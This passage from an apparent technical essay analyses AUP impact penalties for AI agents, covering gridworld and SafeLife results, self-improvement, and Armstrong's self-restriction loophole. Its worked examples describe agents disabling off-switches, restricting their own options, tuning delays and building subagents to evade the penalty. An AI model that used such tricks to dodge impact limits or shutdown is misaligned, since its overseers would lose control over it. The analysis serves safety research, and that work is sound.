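The 2018 version compared futures in which the agent waits for a long time. The simpler formula, which uses Q\* values, extends only one step ahead. Turner remarked in 2020 that under this formula, an agent whose designers plan to switch it off in five minutes would get almost no penalty for preventing the shutdown.

The reason is the definition of Q\*. In Q\*(s,∅), the agent does nothing for one step, and the formula assumes that it then does whatever is best for the auxiliary goal. If that goal is to stay on, the best thing to do is to disable the switch one step later. Turner and colleagues calculate the penalty for an agent that has two steps in which to act and an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it is on. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), and waiting one step before disabling it is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the difference is 1 whatever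 γ is. With γ at 0.996, the value they used in their experiments, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have made it 250.

Inaction rollouts repair this if they run past the shutdown, but only for an agent whose model of the world can predict it.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five levels, each with one side effect to avoid. The agent shouldn't push a crate into a corner (Options), bump into a person who is pacing up and down (Damage), disable its off-switch (Correction), put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt (Offset), or block a pallet on its way to somebody else (Interference). Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the agent received a reward of 1 for finishing the task. A separate score, which the agent never saw, subtracted 2 points for the side effect. In Correction, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling the switch,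 so the best result was to fail the task.

Each agent had 30 auxiliary rewards, which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1 and so contained no information about crates or people. The agents first learned the Q\* values over 6,000 episodes, moving entirely at random for the first 4,000. Most of the agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. Turner and colleagues changed one feature of AUP at a time, and also ran an agent that used relative reachability and one with no penalty.

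| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, no model or rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, initial-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
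| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The last row shows the effect of the absolute value. An agent penalized only for losses behaved as well as full AUP everywhere except in Correction, where it disabled the switch, as expected from the argument about the hiding robot. Relative reachability failed the same level for the same reason. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. If so, the table is evidence for those two choices more than for attainable utility itself.

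The agent without a model left the switch alone when λ was above 1, but at that setting no agent ever reaches its goal. It no longer had a reason to disable the switch, so the result is not evidence that it measured shutdown well.

The agent's own position also affected the results. With a low γ, only nearby rewards count for much, so a single step changed many Q\* values and the agent received a substantial penalty just for moving. A γ of about 0.996 worked best in Options. With γ closer to 1, the Q\* values took too long to learn.

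The most surprising result was that five random rewards were enough. These worlds have very few states, and almost any irreversible push makes a good share of them unreachable. If abilities at different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that was harder to earn with a crate in a corner.

### SafeLife with one random goal

In 2020 Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife, the benchmark based on the Game of Life. A level has billions of states, so a reward that assigned a random number to each one would have been impossible to learn. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this reward, and 3.9 million more learning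 its task with the penalty applied.

The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, with no penalty. On the easiest building task, AUP had 28% of PPO's side effects and earned slightly more reward. On a task of removing red cells, AUP earned about the same reward but avoided only a quarter of the side effects. With more green cells in the way, it had 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. On the hardest task, where new cells kept appearing at random, it had 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward.

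A simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state did better than AUP on side effects in two of the three tasks without random cells. This is unsurprising, because when the world doesn't change by itself, the penalty is close to what the benchmark scores. But its agent earned less reward, and when cells appeared at random it wandered about and usually earned nothing, whereas AUP could still work.

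Turner and colleagues said a single random reward worked because wrecking a pattern reduces how well an agent can achieve most goals, so the damage will show up under almost any goal. Their follow-up tests fit this explanation only in part. On the easiest task, an agent with one auxiliary reward earned 30.9 and had a side-effect score of 2.19. With four auxiliary rewards, it earned 9.6 and did more damage, scoring 3.77. With eight, it earned 0.2. In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task. Turner and colleagues were surprised by the difference and couldn't explain it.

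The penalty weight λ mattered as much as in the gridworlds. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score to 0.99 and the reward to 12.1, and at λ = 5 the agent stopped moving. The agent also used the one-step comparison without rollouts, the version that had failed Correction. None of the four SafeLife tasks involved an off-switch, so the results support AUP's treatment of green cells but don't test how it handles shutdown.

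### Later work on AUP

The experiments did not formally explain why random goals should track the damage people care about. Turner's search for an explanation led to work on power, defined as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) showed that for most reward functions, the best policy avoids deactivation. This helps explain why an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, since an agent that is off can pursue none of them. It also makes the off-switch example more pressing, because it implies that most agents would have an incentive to disable the switch if there were no penalty for doing so.

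Turner had by then become less hopeful about AUP as a safeguard for very capable systems, though one version, which replaces the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own reward, was meant for them. On AXRP, Turner argued that even if a dial could set how much impact an AI may have, competing firms would each have a reason to turn it up a little, and eventually one would turn it up too far. Turner still thought AUP useful for the more modest aim of keeping a robot from breaking things.

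More recent work has mostly borrowed parts of AUP. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends it to agents that are unsure what state they are in, and makes it one of five separate objectives. It ranks above the task, as do deference to people and preserving access to the off-switch. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three weaknesses of the original AUP: it needs optimal Q-values for every auxiliary reward, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their method keeps the sum of absolute differences but computes it from overseers' scores, so it can be used with language models, for which nobody can calculate Q\*.

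### Whose abilities count

Like relative reachability, AUP is indexical because Q\* is the most that this particular agent could achieve, with its own body and from its own position. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* gives twenty billion questions as the contrasting case, because that penalty is the same no matter who changed the variables.

Suppose a robot leaves a building and locks the fire door behind it. The robot can unlock the door by radio, so its attainable utilities hardly change and AUP gives it almost no penalty. The people inside have no radio and can't unlock the door. A measure based on a list of variables would count the locked door as a change if the list included the door. If the robot breaks its own arm instead, AUP gives it a large penalty, although the people in the building may have lost very little. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*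 (2026), which proposes a safety rule based on harm to the person an AI looks after, likewise objects that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options.

AUP uses the agent's power as a proxy for everyone's, so it counts some changes to the agent by design. A broken arm, a flat battery with no charger in reach, a locked closet and a disabled off-switch all count. AUP doesn't exempt any of these for being internal to the agent, and it doesn't need a boundary between agent and environment to detect them. It only counts changes that alter what the agent could achieve, which many internal changes don't.

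The password the robot copied from a note on the wall shows how narrow this test can be. Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for emptying the bank account, which takes ten steps once the robot has the password. With γ at 0.996, the robot could get about 0.961 if it copies the password now and 0.957 if it waits a step first. The penalty is only 0.004, because a robot standing next to the note could already get into the account. If the owner is about to take the note down, and the comparison uses a rollout that runs past that moment, the idle robot's value drops to 0 and the penalty for copying is 0.96. AUP can therefore detect a stored password that every score in the five-variable example missed, but only when copying it gives the robot something it would otherwise have lost the chance to get. A faster planning program is harder to detect, because Q\* is already calculated for an agent that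 finds the best plan.

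## Whether becoming more capable counts as an effect

A robot that installs a better planning program has changed nothing in the room, but it may now be able to do far more there. Turner argued in 2018 that AUP would penalize such upgrades, and one of the proposal's main aims was to stop agents from improving themselves without limit. The argument is plausible when stated informally, but the formula's definition of ability poses a problem for it.

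### Turner's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. An agent improves itself because it expects to benefit. The improvement must therefore make it more capable for at least one step of the period it is planning for, which Turner called an epoch and imagined lasting about a century.
2. AUP measures the agent's abilities over a horizon at least as long as the epoch, so it covers the time when the benefit arrives.
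3. A general improvement, such as a powerful new search algorithm, helps with almost every goal. Tuning an existing algorithm for one job helps with few others.
4. AUP adds up the changes in ability across many goals and counts gains as well as losses. A general improvement therefore incurs a large penalty and a narrow one a small penalty.
5. The agent can gain at most 1 from its own goal, so it never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1. It will make only the small, task-specific improvements it needs.

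Turner conjectured that this would prevent an uncontrolled takeoff. An agent starts trying to improve itself once it realises what it would gain, and the same realisation would raise its estimate of the penalty.

The 2018 penalty can miss temporary improvements. Suppose someone offers the robot a second arm for an hour, and it can't accept later. The arm would raise its maximum score at stacking crates from 0.5 to 0.8. The penalty compares abilities after the agent has finished its plan and waited. By then the arm has been returned, so the maximum score is 0.5 whether or not the robot accepted, and the penalty is 0. Turner therefore added an immediate penalty, which measures ability from the next step and is 0.3 here, and had the agent use the larger of the two penalties. This ignores the smaller penalty, but the two together can't exceed twice the larger, so Turner suggested halving the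 agent's impact budget to compensate.

Turner still listed self-improvement among the proposal's flaws, writing that there were informal reasons to expect a heavy penalty for it but that the set-up didn't allow a formal treatment. The formal model doesn't include whatever picks the agent's actions, so a better planner would change nothing in the model.

### The best possible policy

In both the 2018 formula and the later one that uses Q\*, attainable utility is what the best possible policy would achieve, so it doesn't depend on how well the agent actually chooses actions. The 2018 formula takes the best action at each future step, averages over what the agent might then observe, and repeats this to the end of the horizon.

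Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for solving a sliding puzzle that always has a solution. The robot finds a solution 40% of the time with its old planning program and would find one 90% of the time with a new program.

| | After doing nothing | After the upgrade | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy (Q\*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot's actual policy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

AUP uses the first row. Discounting makes no difference, because installing the program and doing nothing both take one step. Adding more puzzles doesn't help either, since the best possible policy already solves all of them.

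The argument therefore uses "ability" in two senses. In the first step, it means what the agent will actually achieve, which is why the agent wants the upgrade. In the fourth, it means the most that any policy could achieve with the same body in the same place. A better planner increases only the first kind of ability. Naiff and Goel repeat the claim that AUP discourages self-improvement, calling it a bonus of the method, but they define the penalty with Q\*, which makes the claim false for upgrades to the planner.

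Turner illustrated the gap on AXRP with two people who are both terrible at chess. Each has the power to win, because each could beat the other by playing perfectly. Filan found it odd that everyone is so powerful as long as everyone is bad. If one of them studies for a year, that player's power stays the same, since perfect play would have won anyway. The opponent's power falls, because there may no longer be any way to beat the stronger player. By this definition, getting better at chess changes only other people's power.

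When a reader asked what would stop a powerful agent from exploiting internal changes that the penalty ignores, Turner answered that if such a change doesn't appear in the formal model, an agent following the optimal policy can't predict any benefit from it and so won't make it. If the change does appear in the model, Turner wasn't sure what would happen. The first half of the answer is right about an ideal agent, because a robot that already plans perfectly gains nothing from a better planner, so leaving that change unpenalized does no harm.

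Real agents don't plan perfectly, though, and they can learn that upgrades help. A robot that has solved more puzzles after each past update could come to expect another 0.5 from the next one. It would then weigh a realistic estimate of its own gain against a penalty of 0, because the penalty is calculated for an ideal agent. Turner acknowledged on AXRP that optimal policies are "pretty unrealistic in real world settings", and later agreed with a critic that it had been a mistake to think in terms of them at all.

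The obvious alternative is to use the second row of the table. AUP's usual scale would divide the change of 0.5 by the 0.4 the robot could expect after doing nothing, giving a scaled penalty of 1.25. That is more than the penalty of 1 for losing every ability it has. The designers would also have to estimate how well the robot would do at goals it has never pursued. Practice would count as impact too, so the penalty would discourage the robot from learning where the vases are, even though this would make it better at many things, including not breaking them.

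*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* treats imperfect planning differently, as an error to keep within bounds. Its guarantees allow the agent's plans to fall short of the best by a small amount, ε, and its learned objectives to be slightly wrong, which makes the result more realistic. An agent that reduces its own shortfall moves closer to the theory's assumptions, but the allowance does not count this improvement as an impact.

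### Stronger arms and faster motors

Upgrades to the body are different because they can change what the best policy achieves. If the robot's arm can't lift a certain crate, no policy can get the crate onto a shelf, so Q\* for that goal is 0. A stronger arm might raise Q\* to 1, and AUP would count that gain as impact.

Becoming faster also counts, and how much depends on the discount factor γ. If new motors cut a journey from ten steps to five, the discounted value of a reward of 1 at the end rises from 0.35 to 0.59 when γ is 0.9, but only from 0.96 to 0.98 when γ is 0.996.

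Whether a faster processor counts as an effect can depend on how the designers divided time into steps. If the robot still acts once a second and merely chooses better, Q\* stays the same. If it can now act ten times a second, it may be able to catch a falling vase that no policy could have caught before, and Q\* goes up.

AUP can also give a large upgrade a small penalty because few of the measured goals need it. On AXRP, Turner imagined someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could use a step to upgrade the teleporter to reach that place too. With ten equally weighted goals, one for each of ten places including the forbidden one, the upgrade changes only one goal's value from 0 to 1, so the average change is 0.1. Most agents would have little reason to incur even this small penalty, since they could already teleport straight to wherever they wanted to be.

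All these figures assume that the agent can take the upgrade now but not later. If the stronger arm will still be on the workbench in a minute, the penalty for fitting it now is only about 0.004 with γ at 0.996, the same as for copying a password that would stay on the wall.

AUP penalizes an upgrade more if it takes longer to build. Suppose the arm takes 100 steps to make and gives a reward of 1 when finished. Each step of work brings the reward one step closer than idling would. Before scaling, these differences add up to 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 0.33. For a project of 1,000 steps, the total is about 0.98. So AUP does discourage long efforts to build physical capacity, though much less than comparing the robot with and without the arm would suggest. The 2018 version might be stricter, since it divided by the penalty for making a single paperclip, and even 0.004 could be large relative to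 that penalty.

Once the robot has the arm, scaling can weaken the penalty the designers intended. In the earlier example, walking through the vase had a scaled penalty of 5.5/10, or 0.55. If the new arm adds 10 to what the robot could earn from goals unrelated to the vase, the scale becomes 20 and the penalty for the same breakage drops to about 0.28.

A better planner doesn't affect the scale, so the upgraded robot is still penalized as heavily as before for each vase. But it can get more done within the same limit. Turner expected that an agent with a solar system's worth of computing power would keep roughly the same impact budget but might make several times as many paperclips, because it would find more efficient ways to use that budget. Such an agent would presumably also be better at finding plans whose impact the penalty underestimates.

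### When the agent has to learn its own abilities

Agents can calculate Q\* exactly only in small worlds. Elsewhere they use estimates, which change as they learn. Suppose a robot discovers that a door leads to a battery charger, and its estimate for the goal "reach the charger" rises from 0 to 0.9. AUP might seem to penalize the robot for learning this.

AUP doesn't penalize the discovery itself, because it takes the values for acting and for doing nothing from the same set of estimates, and the discovery raises both. But the discovery does change the penalty for other actions. Locking the door used to carry no penalty under this goal, and now it carries one of up to 0.9.

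In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a move could raise the agent's auxiliary value estimates but never lower them. After each move, the agent checked whether the new route gave the square it had left a higher value for each auxiliary reward, and kept the old value if not. Turner and colleagues updated their auxiliary estimates at the same time as the agent's policy, and these estimates could rise or fall. They proved that the penalized reward converges with probability 1, so in a small, unchanging world the standard eventually stops changing. The proof doesn't cover an agent that keeps meeting new situations.

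In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues removed the problem by freezing the estimates of the agent's abilities before training it on its task. On the easiest task, the agent began this training at step 1.1 million, matched the unpenalized agent's reward by step 2.5 million, and had overtaken it by step 2.8 million. Because the estimates were frozen, none of the skill it gained could affect the penalty. This is sensible during training, when the designers want the agent to learn, but the result does not support the claim that AUP limits self-improvement. Neither SafeLife nor the five gridworlds contained an upgrade that the agent could choose to install.

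Turner expected AUP to be less reliable for less intelligent agents, because they wouldn't understand how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected. For example, an agent that doesn't know spare batteries help with nearly every goal will underestimate the impact of collecting them.

An agent that learns more might also drift away from what people mean by impact. If it revises its model of the world, it could stop treating something people care about as a large change. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and no longer regards private blasphemy as grave. In 2023, they found little research on how impact measures respond when an agent revises its model, and they considered the problem as important as choosing a baseline.

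### Improvements that help only one goal

Turner's conclusion allows narrow improvements, and an agent might try to make a powerful improvement look narrow. For example, a planning program could check which goal the robot is pursuing and work only for the robot's own goal. Even a penalty based on actual ability would then measure no change in the robot's ability to achieve any of 30 random auxiliary goals.

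The 2018 version includes the agent's own goal among those it measures, but this may not help much. In the full theory, a goal's weight halves with every extra bit in the program that describes it, so a goal that takes 100 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The paint example avoided this by giving four goals equal weight. In 2020, Turner proposed measuring only the agent's ability to achieve its own reward, so that unchanged abilities elsewhere could no longer obscure an improvement there. This measure would detect a stronger arm that works for one goal, but not a better planner, because it still uses the value of the best possible policy.

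Turner's earlier answer was a separate check called intent verification. An agent that is simply working towards its goal should take only steps that help with it. Steps meant to lower the penalty, such as delaying an impact until after the epoch ends, usually don't help. The check compares how well the agent could do at its goal, ignoring the penalty, after taking the action and after doing nothing. If the action doesn't give a strictly higher value, the agent receives a penalty of 1.01, which is more than it could ever gain.

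Turner thought this check would stop improvements that work only while the agent is maximising its penalized goal, since they don't help with the original one. But the program in the example does help with the original goal, so a designer would want the check to let it through or block it for a clear reason. The result again depends on the definition. Like the main penalty, the check uses the value of the best possible policy, which a better planner doesn't raise. The check therefore blocks an upgrade that the main penalty misses, but only because it doesn't count the upgrade as useful.

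For the same reason, the check can block ordinary work. In the paint example, the value of the agent's own goal was 1 whether it spilled the paint or did nothing, because it could still spill the paint later. If the square only has to be painted by the end of the epoch, spilling the paint fails the check and the agent never does its job. A goal that rewards finishing early would avoid this. Turner conceded that the check might be too strict, but preferred that to one that was too lax.

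The check also assumes that actions are small. If "go to the workshop and fetch a screwdriver" is a single action, the robot can install a new arm on the way, and the trip as a whole still helps with its task. Turner suggested allowing only actions that an agent with no penalty would choose or nearly choose, and stopping when the plan's impact became too large. But an agent with no penalty might well improve itself, so this version offers less protection against upgrades. Neither version covers an agent that improves through practice, because each step of practice can also be useful work. Turner and colleagues left intent verification out of the formula they tested in the gridworlds, so those results don't show whether it works.

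### Charging for thought

Thinking also uses energy, and an agent with less energy can do less. Turner speculated that this might put a natural limit on how hard an AUP agent tries. The worry was that an agent told to keep its impact low might search through bizarre plans to reduce its impact by tiny amounts. If searching had an impact, the agent would have a reason to stop at a good enough plan, perhaps by adopting a milder decision rule.

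Suppose each minute of planning drains 1% of the robot's battery, which lowers its score by 0.01. The robot completes its task 40% of the time with no planning, 70% with ten minutes of planning, and 75% with twenty. After subtracting the battery penalty, its expected scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.55, so of these options it plans for ten minutes.

This avoids the worst result of the argument from thinking, because the penalty is for the energy used and the designer can see how large it is. But the penalty is still a poor guide to danger, since ten minutes of planning a route around the vase drains the battery as much as ten minutes of planning a bank robbery.

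Penalizing the robot for thinking also gives it a reason to upgrade itself to think more efficiently. If a new planning program finds the same plan in one minute, the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the robot's expected score rises from 0.6 to 0.69.

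## Giving up one's own options to lower the penalty

An agent can lower some penalties by making itself less capable. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) explains how. AUP and relative reachability define impact by what the agent could do in future, which the agent can change through self-restriction, meaning the removal of some of its own options. Armstrong's general result is that self-restriction weakens the penalty, turning a ban on being able to do something into a ban on doing it.

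The loophole exists because V\* is a maximum over the policies available to the agent. Suppose a robot can reach a charger by three routes that take 8, 12 and 15 moves. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the routes have values of 0.43, 0.28 and 0.21, so V\* is 0.43. If the shortest route has stairs and the robot disables its ability to climb them, V\* falls to 0.28, even though the charger and the stairs have not changed. Giving up one of the longer routes would leave V\* at 0.43. Removing options can lower V\* or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

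### The corridor world

Armstrong's example is a gridworld with two buttons. The robot gets a reward of 1 for its task, standing on the blue button. The red button provides the only auxiliary reward, also 1, so the penalty depends on how quickly the robot could reach that button. The robot starts eight moves from the red button and can take either of two routes to the blue one. A short corridor takes nine moves and passes right beside the red button. A winding corridor takes 28 moves and never comes within eight moves of the red button. A one-way door just before the blue button keeps the robot from going back.

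The first case uses the inaction baseline and penalises only increases in ability. An idle robot would stay where it started, so the baseline ability is always 0.9⁸, or 0.43. When the robot is two moves from the red button, its ability is 0.81 and the penalty is 0.38. At one move away, the penalty is 0.47. With λ at 1, the penalties for the seven moves towards the red button add up to 0.99 after discounting, while pressing the blue button in nine moves is worth only 0.39. The robot therefore takes the winding corridor, which has no penalty, and earns 0.9²⁸, or 0.05.

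Now suppose the robot can disable its own ability to turn. The red button is off to one side of the short corridor, so a robot that can only walk straight ahead can never reach it. Its measured ability stays at 0 throughout the walk, which is below the baseline, so a penalty on increases is also 0. The robot walks past the red button and earns 0.39, more than seven times as much as before. Disabling the turn would be worthwhile if it took fewer than 19 steps.

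The robot can avoid the penalty for being able to press the red button, but it still incurs a penalty for pressing it. If the button lay in the middle of the short corridor, the robot's ability to press it would rise from 0.43 to 1 as the robot walked straight towards it. Armstrong compares the weakened penalty to twenty billion questions, which limits changes to variables but not an agent's power to change them.

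Even this remaining protection depends on the exact definition of the auxiliary reward. In one of Armstrong's variants, a robot gets the reward only if it stays on the red button for an odd number of steps. A robot that had programmed itself to always stay for two steps could walk over the button without raising its measured ability.

### A restriction on something the robot would never do

The robot in the corridor has the task of pressing the blue button and no reason to press the red one. It still gives up the ability to press the red button, because the penalty counts actions it could take, even if it never would. People, by contrast, usually bind themselves because they expect to be tempted. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the sirens.

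An agent is called time-inconsistent if it gives up reward to restrict its later choices. Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) attributes this behaviour to the penalty's maximum over the agent's own policies, and not to the stepwise baseline. If a penalty depends only on the environment, the current state and a baseline state, it is just another reward function, and an agent maximising that function has no reason to limit its future actions, even when the baseline resets at every step. The incentive appears once the penalty also depends on the actions available to the agent, as a maximum over its policies does.

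By this test, "twenty billion questions" gives an agent no reason to restrict itself. The same can be true of Overman and Bayati's method, which accepts any scoring function in place of Q-values. A score that measured damage to files would not give the agent a reason to restrict itself, but a score that measured how much the agent could now do would.

Armstrong adds that a designer can describe the disabled robot in two ways. Either its list of actions has become shorter, or the list is the same but the robot has entered a state in which "turn" does nothing. Under the second description, the robot counts as time-consistent, because it has only moved from one state to another. But it behaves the same way under both descriptions, since it still has an incentive to reach the state where it can't turn. Treating the turning mechanism as part of the world rather than part of the agent therefore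 doesn't remove the loophole.

One reader objected that an agent may have no action that gives up its own options. If the designers' model doesn't include the agent breaking its own legs, the agent can't plan to do it, and if it happens anyway, the designers have made a separate mistake in the model. This is a fair description of a gridworld, but a physical robot can usually jam a joint or delete a driver, whether or not anyone listed these as actions.

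### Penalties on gains, losses or both

Krakovna and colleagues put relative reachability and AUP into a common form:

penalty = Σ wᵢ · f(Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(actual))

The weights wᵢ set how much each ability counts, and the function f sets which changes count. Using max(x, 0) penalizes only losses of ability, |x| penalizes both losses and gains, and max(−x, 0) penalizes only gains. Designers can combine any of these functions with any baseline, and the combination determines whether disabling the turn lowers the penalty.

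The table compares two robots that both take the short corridor. One can still turn, and the other disabled its ability to turn before setting off. The figures are penalties before discounting and before multiplying by λ.

| Penalty on | Baseline | Robot that can turn | Robot that can't turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Inaction | rises from 0.05 to 0.47 per step near the red button | 0 |
| Gains | Stepwise | 0.47 in total | 0 |
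| Losses | Inaction | 0.43 per step, once through the door | 0.43 per step, from the start |
| Losses | Stepwise | 0.90 in total | 0.43 once |
| Both | Inaction | as for gains, then 0.43 per step once through the door | 0.43 per step, from the start |
| Both | Stepwise | 1.37 in total | 0.43 once |

The inaction baseline always compares the robot with an idle one that never disabled anything, so the lost ability is penalized again at every step, just as a vase rescued from a conveyor belt is. The stepwise baseline starts each comparison from the robot's current condition. Once the robot has disabled its ability to turn, that ability is 0 whether it acts or stands idle, so there is no further penalty.

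The stepwise totals for the robot that can turn come from the changes in its ability along the corridor. Its ability rises from 0.43 to 0.90 as it approaches the red button, a gain of 0.47, and falls to 0 by the time the door closes behind it, a loss of 0.90. The robot that can't turn loses 0.43 at the start, and its ability doesn't change after that.

If the penalty counts only gains, an agent can lower it by restricting itself, under both the inaction and the stepwise baseline. This doesn't work when the penalty counts losses and uses the inaction baseline, because disabling the turn only makes the penalty start earlier. Under the stepwise baseline, restricting itself earns the agent a smaller penalty than an ordinary walk does, even when losses count.

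### Does counting losses close the loophole?

The natural reply to Armstrong is that AUP already penalizes losses as well as gains. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value to deal with an agent that avoids shutdown, but it also penalizes an agent for crippling itself. In the corridor with the inaction baseline and λ at 1, the robot that can't turn accumulates a discounted penalty of about 2.4 over its nine moves, compared with about 1.3 for the robot that can, so the robot has no reason to disable anything.

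But AUP normally uses the stepwise baseline, where the loss counts only once. With λ at 0.67, the value used in the gridworld experiments, disabling the turn and then taking the short corridor is worth 0.39 − 0.29 = 0.10. Taking the same corridor without disabling anything is worth −0.05 after discounting, and the winding corridor is worth at most 0.05. The robot therefore disables its turn, even though the penalty counts losses in full.

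These figures leave out AUP's scale, as Armstrong's example does. With the scale included, losing the only measured ability would incur a penalty of λ, and this robot would stay where it was. The penalty is smaller when an agent can restrict itself more narrowly. For an agent with thirty equally valuable auxiliary rewards, a restriction that removed just one of those abilities would incur a penalty of λ/30, or about 0.02.

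The restriction can also be temporary. In another of Armstrong's examples, a robot starts seven moves from a red button, and its direct route to the blue button passes within three moves of the red one. Walking that route raises its ability to reach the red button from 0.48 to 0.73 and then lowers it again, for a total stepwise penalty of 0.50. Instead, the robot can block itself from moving south for 31 steps. It could then reach the red button only after 34 steps, so its ability drops at once to 0.03 and the penalty is 0.45. The walk adds no further penalty. When the block expires, the robot regains its ability without a penalty, because the block would have expired at the same moment if the robot had stayed idle.

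### Little cash and a bank card

Armstrong also has an answer for a penalty on both gains and losses with the inaction baseline, where permanently disabling the turn doesn't help the agent. The agent needs a restriction that keeps its ability exactly at the baseline level. Armstrong compares this to someone who must carry little cash without losing the ability to get more. They can spend or drop their cash and keep a bank card in their pocket.

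The robot can do something similar with a delay. Suppose it programs itself so that it can turn towards the red button only after waiting, and sets the wait so that the whole trip always takes eight moves:

| Distance from the red button | Required wait | Total time | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.43 |

If the one-way door is removed, the robot can walk the whole short corridor with its ability fixed at 0.43, so the penalty is 0 under every combination in the earlier table. It also never has to wait, because it never heads for the red button. This works only if the robot can't cancel the delay at will. If it could, the best policy for reaching the red button would start by cancelling the delay, and V\* would include that policy.

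An agent can easily keep one ability constant, but keeping thirty constant at once is much harder, since a delay that corrects one may disturb another. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* acknowledges this but gives two reasons to expect an agent to manage it. A capable agent has far more actions to choose from than a robot in a corridor, and it only needs to bring the penalty below what its task would otherwise incur, not to zero. Naiff and Goel make the related point, about penalties on lost ability, that a sufficiently powerful agent can do a great deal to the world while keeping its own abilities intact, because it has so many ways to achieve each goal. A second agent allows finer adjustments than a single locked joint, which is why Armstrong used subagents for most of the examples.

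No experiment in these gridworlds has yet given an AUP agent a way to restrict itself, so the only evidence is the formula and small worked examples. These are enough to show that the incentive exists, but not how often a trained agent would discover a restriction that balanced many abilities. My figures for one button are little help in estimating that.

Turner largely accepted the argument in 2020 and wondered whether some design would give an agent no reason to restrict itself. Measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own goal removes the loophole in the corridor example, because disabling the turn doesn't change how quickly the robot could reach the blue button. If disabling the turn did lower that ability, the robot would be giving up its own reward. Armstrong's objection to that version relies on the agent building a subagent.

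### When a restriction is welcome

Some self-restriction is exactly what designers want. Suppose a workshop robot with a saw locks the blade before it walks among people. One of its auxiliary rewards is for cutting a plank one move away, which is worth 0.90 while the saw works. The stepwise penalty for locking the blade then depends on the lock:

- A catch that the robot can release in one step lowers its ability to 0.81, for a penalty of 0.09.
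- A catch that takes ten steps to release lowers it to 0.31, for a penalty of 0.59.
- A lock that only the owner can open lowers it to 0, for a penalty of 0.90.

A penalty on losses discourages more secure locks more strongly. A penalty on gains alone wouldn't penalize the robot for locking its saw, but it also wouldn't penalize the robot in the corridor for disabling its ability to turn.

The earlier agent with two steps in which to disable its off-switch is a starker case. Its auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With γ at 0.996, it could still get 249 after doing nothing for one step, but at most 2 after giving up the ability to touch the switch. One-step AUP therefore penalizes it by almost 250 for making itself easier to shut down. A rollout that runs past the shutdown removes this penalty, because the agent is off in both futures.

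In all these cases the measure compares only abilities before and after, so a fall from 0.43 to 0 counts the same whatever the reason for it. Whether the restriction makes anyone safer depends on whether the ability was itself the danger or a proxy for it. If the only danger in the corridor is that somebody might press the red button, a robot that can't turn is safer than one that can. Armstrong suggests that a robot lingering near the button might instead have a small chance of escaping into the outside world. The ability to press the button would then be a proxy for being close to it, and disabling the turn would remove the ability but leave the robot just as close.

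AUP's random auxiliary rewards are all stand-ins in this sense. Suppose the only auxiliary reward affected by a certain vase is one for carrying it to a table, and the owner has locked the robot's gripper for safety. The robot can't carry the vase whether it is whole or broken, so smashing it no longer adds to the penalty, and the owner's sensible precaution has left the vase unprotected. The robot couldn't gain by locking the gripper itself just before smashing the vase, because the penalty would count the same lost ability when it locked the gripper.

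Turner's intent check, which blocks steps that don't help with the agent's own goal, doesn't distinguish good restrictions from bad ones either. It would block disabling the turn, because that doesn't bring the agent closer to the blue button. But it would also block a good restriction such as locking a saw, because that doesn't help with carpentry.

The reader who questioned whether agents have such actions also suggested that an evaluator outside the agent calculate the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. In the corridor, the robot would incur the full 0.47 beside the red button whether or not it could turn. The same rule would treat a robot with a securely locked saw as though it could start cutting, so locking the saw would never lower its penalty. If the evaluator accounted for restrictions, the reader pointed out, an agent might promise to follow whichever policy achieved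 its goal with the smallest penalty. An evaluator that accepted the promise would ignore every other policy, and so would miss the abilities it was supposed to measure.

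## Building a second agent that the penalty does not measure

A robot that jams its own joint loses an ability outright. If it builds a second robot instead, that robot can have the ability, and the first gives up only control over it. A subagent is an agent that another agent builds or programs and that then acts on its own. AUP calculates what the first agent could achieve, so the subagent's abilities affect the penalty only if the first agent could use them.

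### The robot that must not learn to teleport

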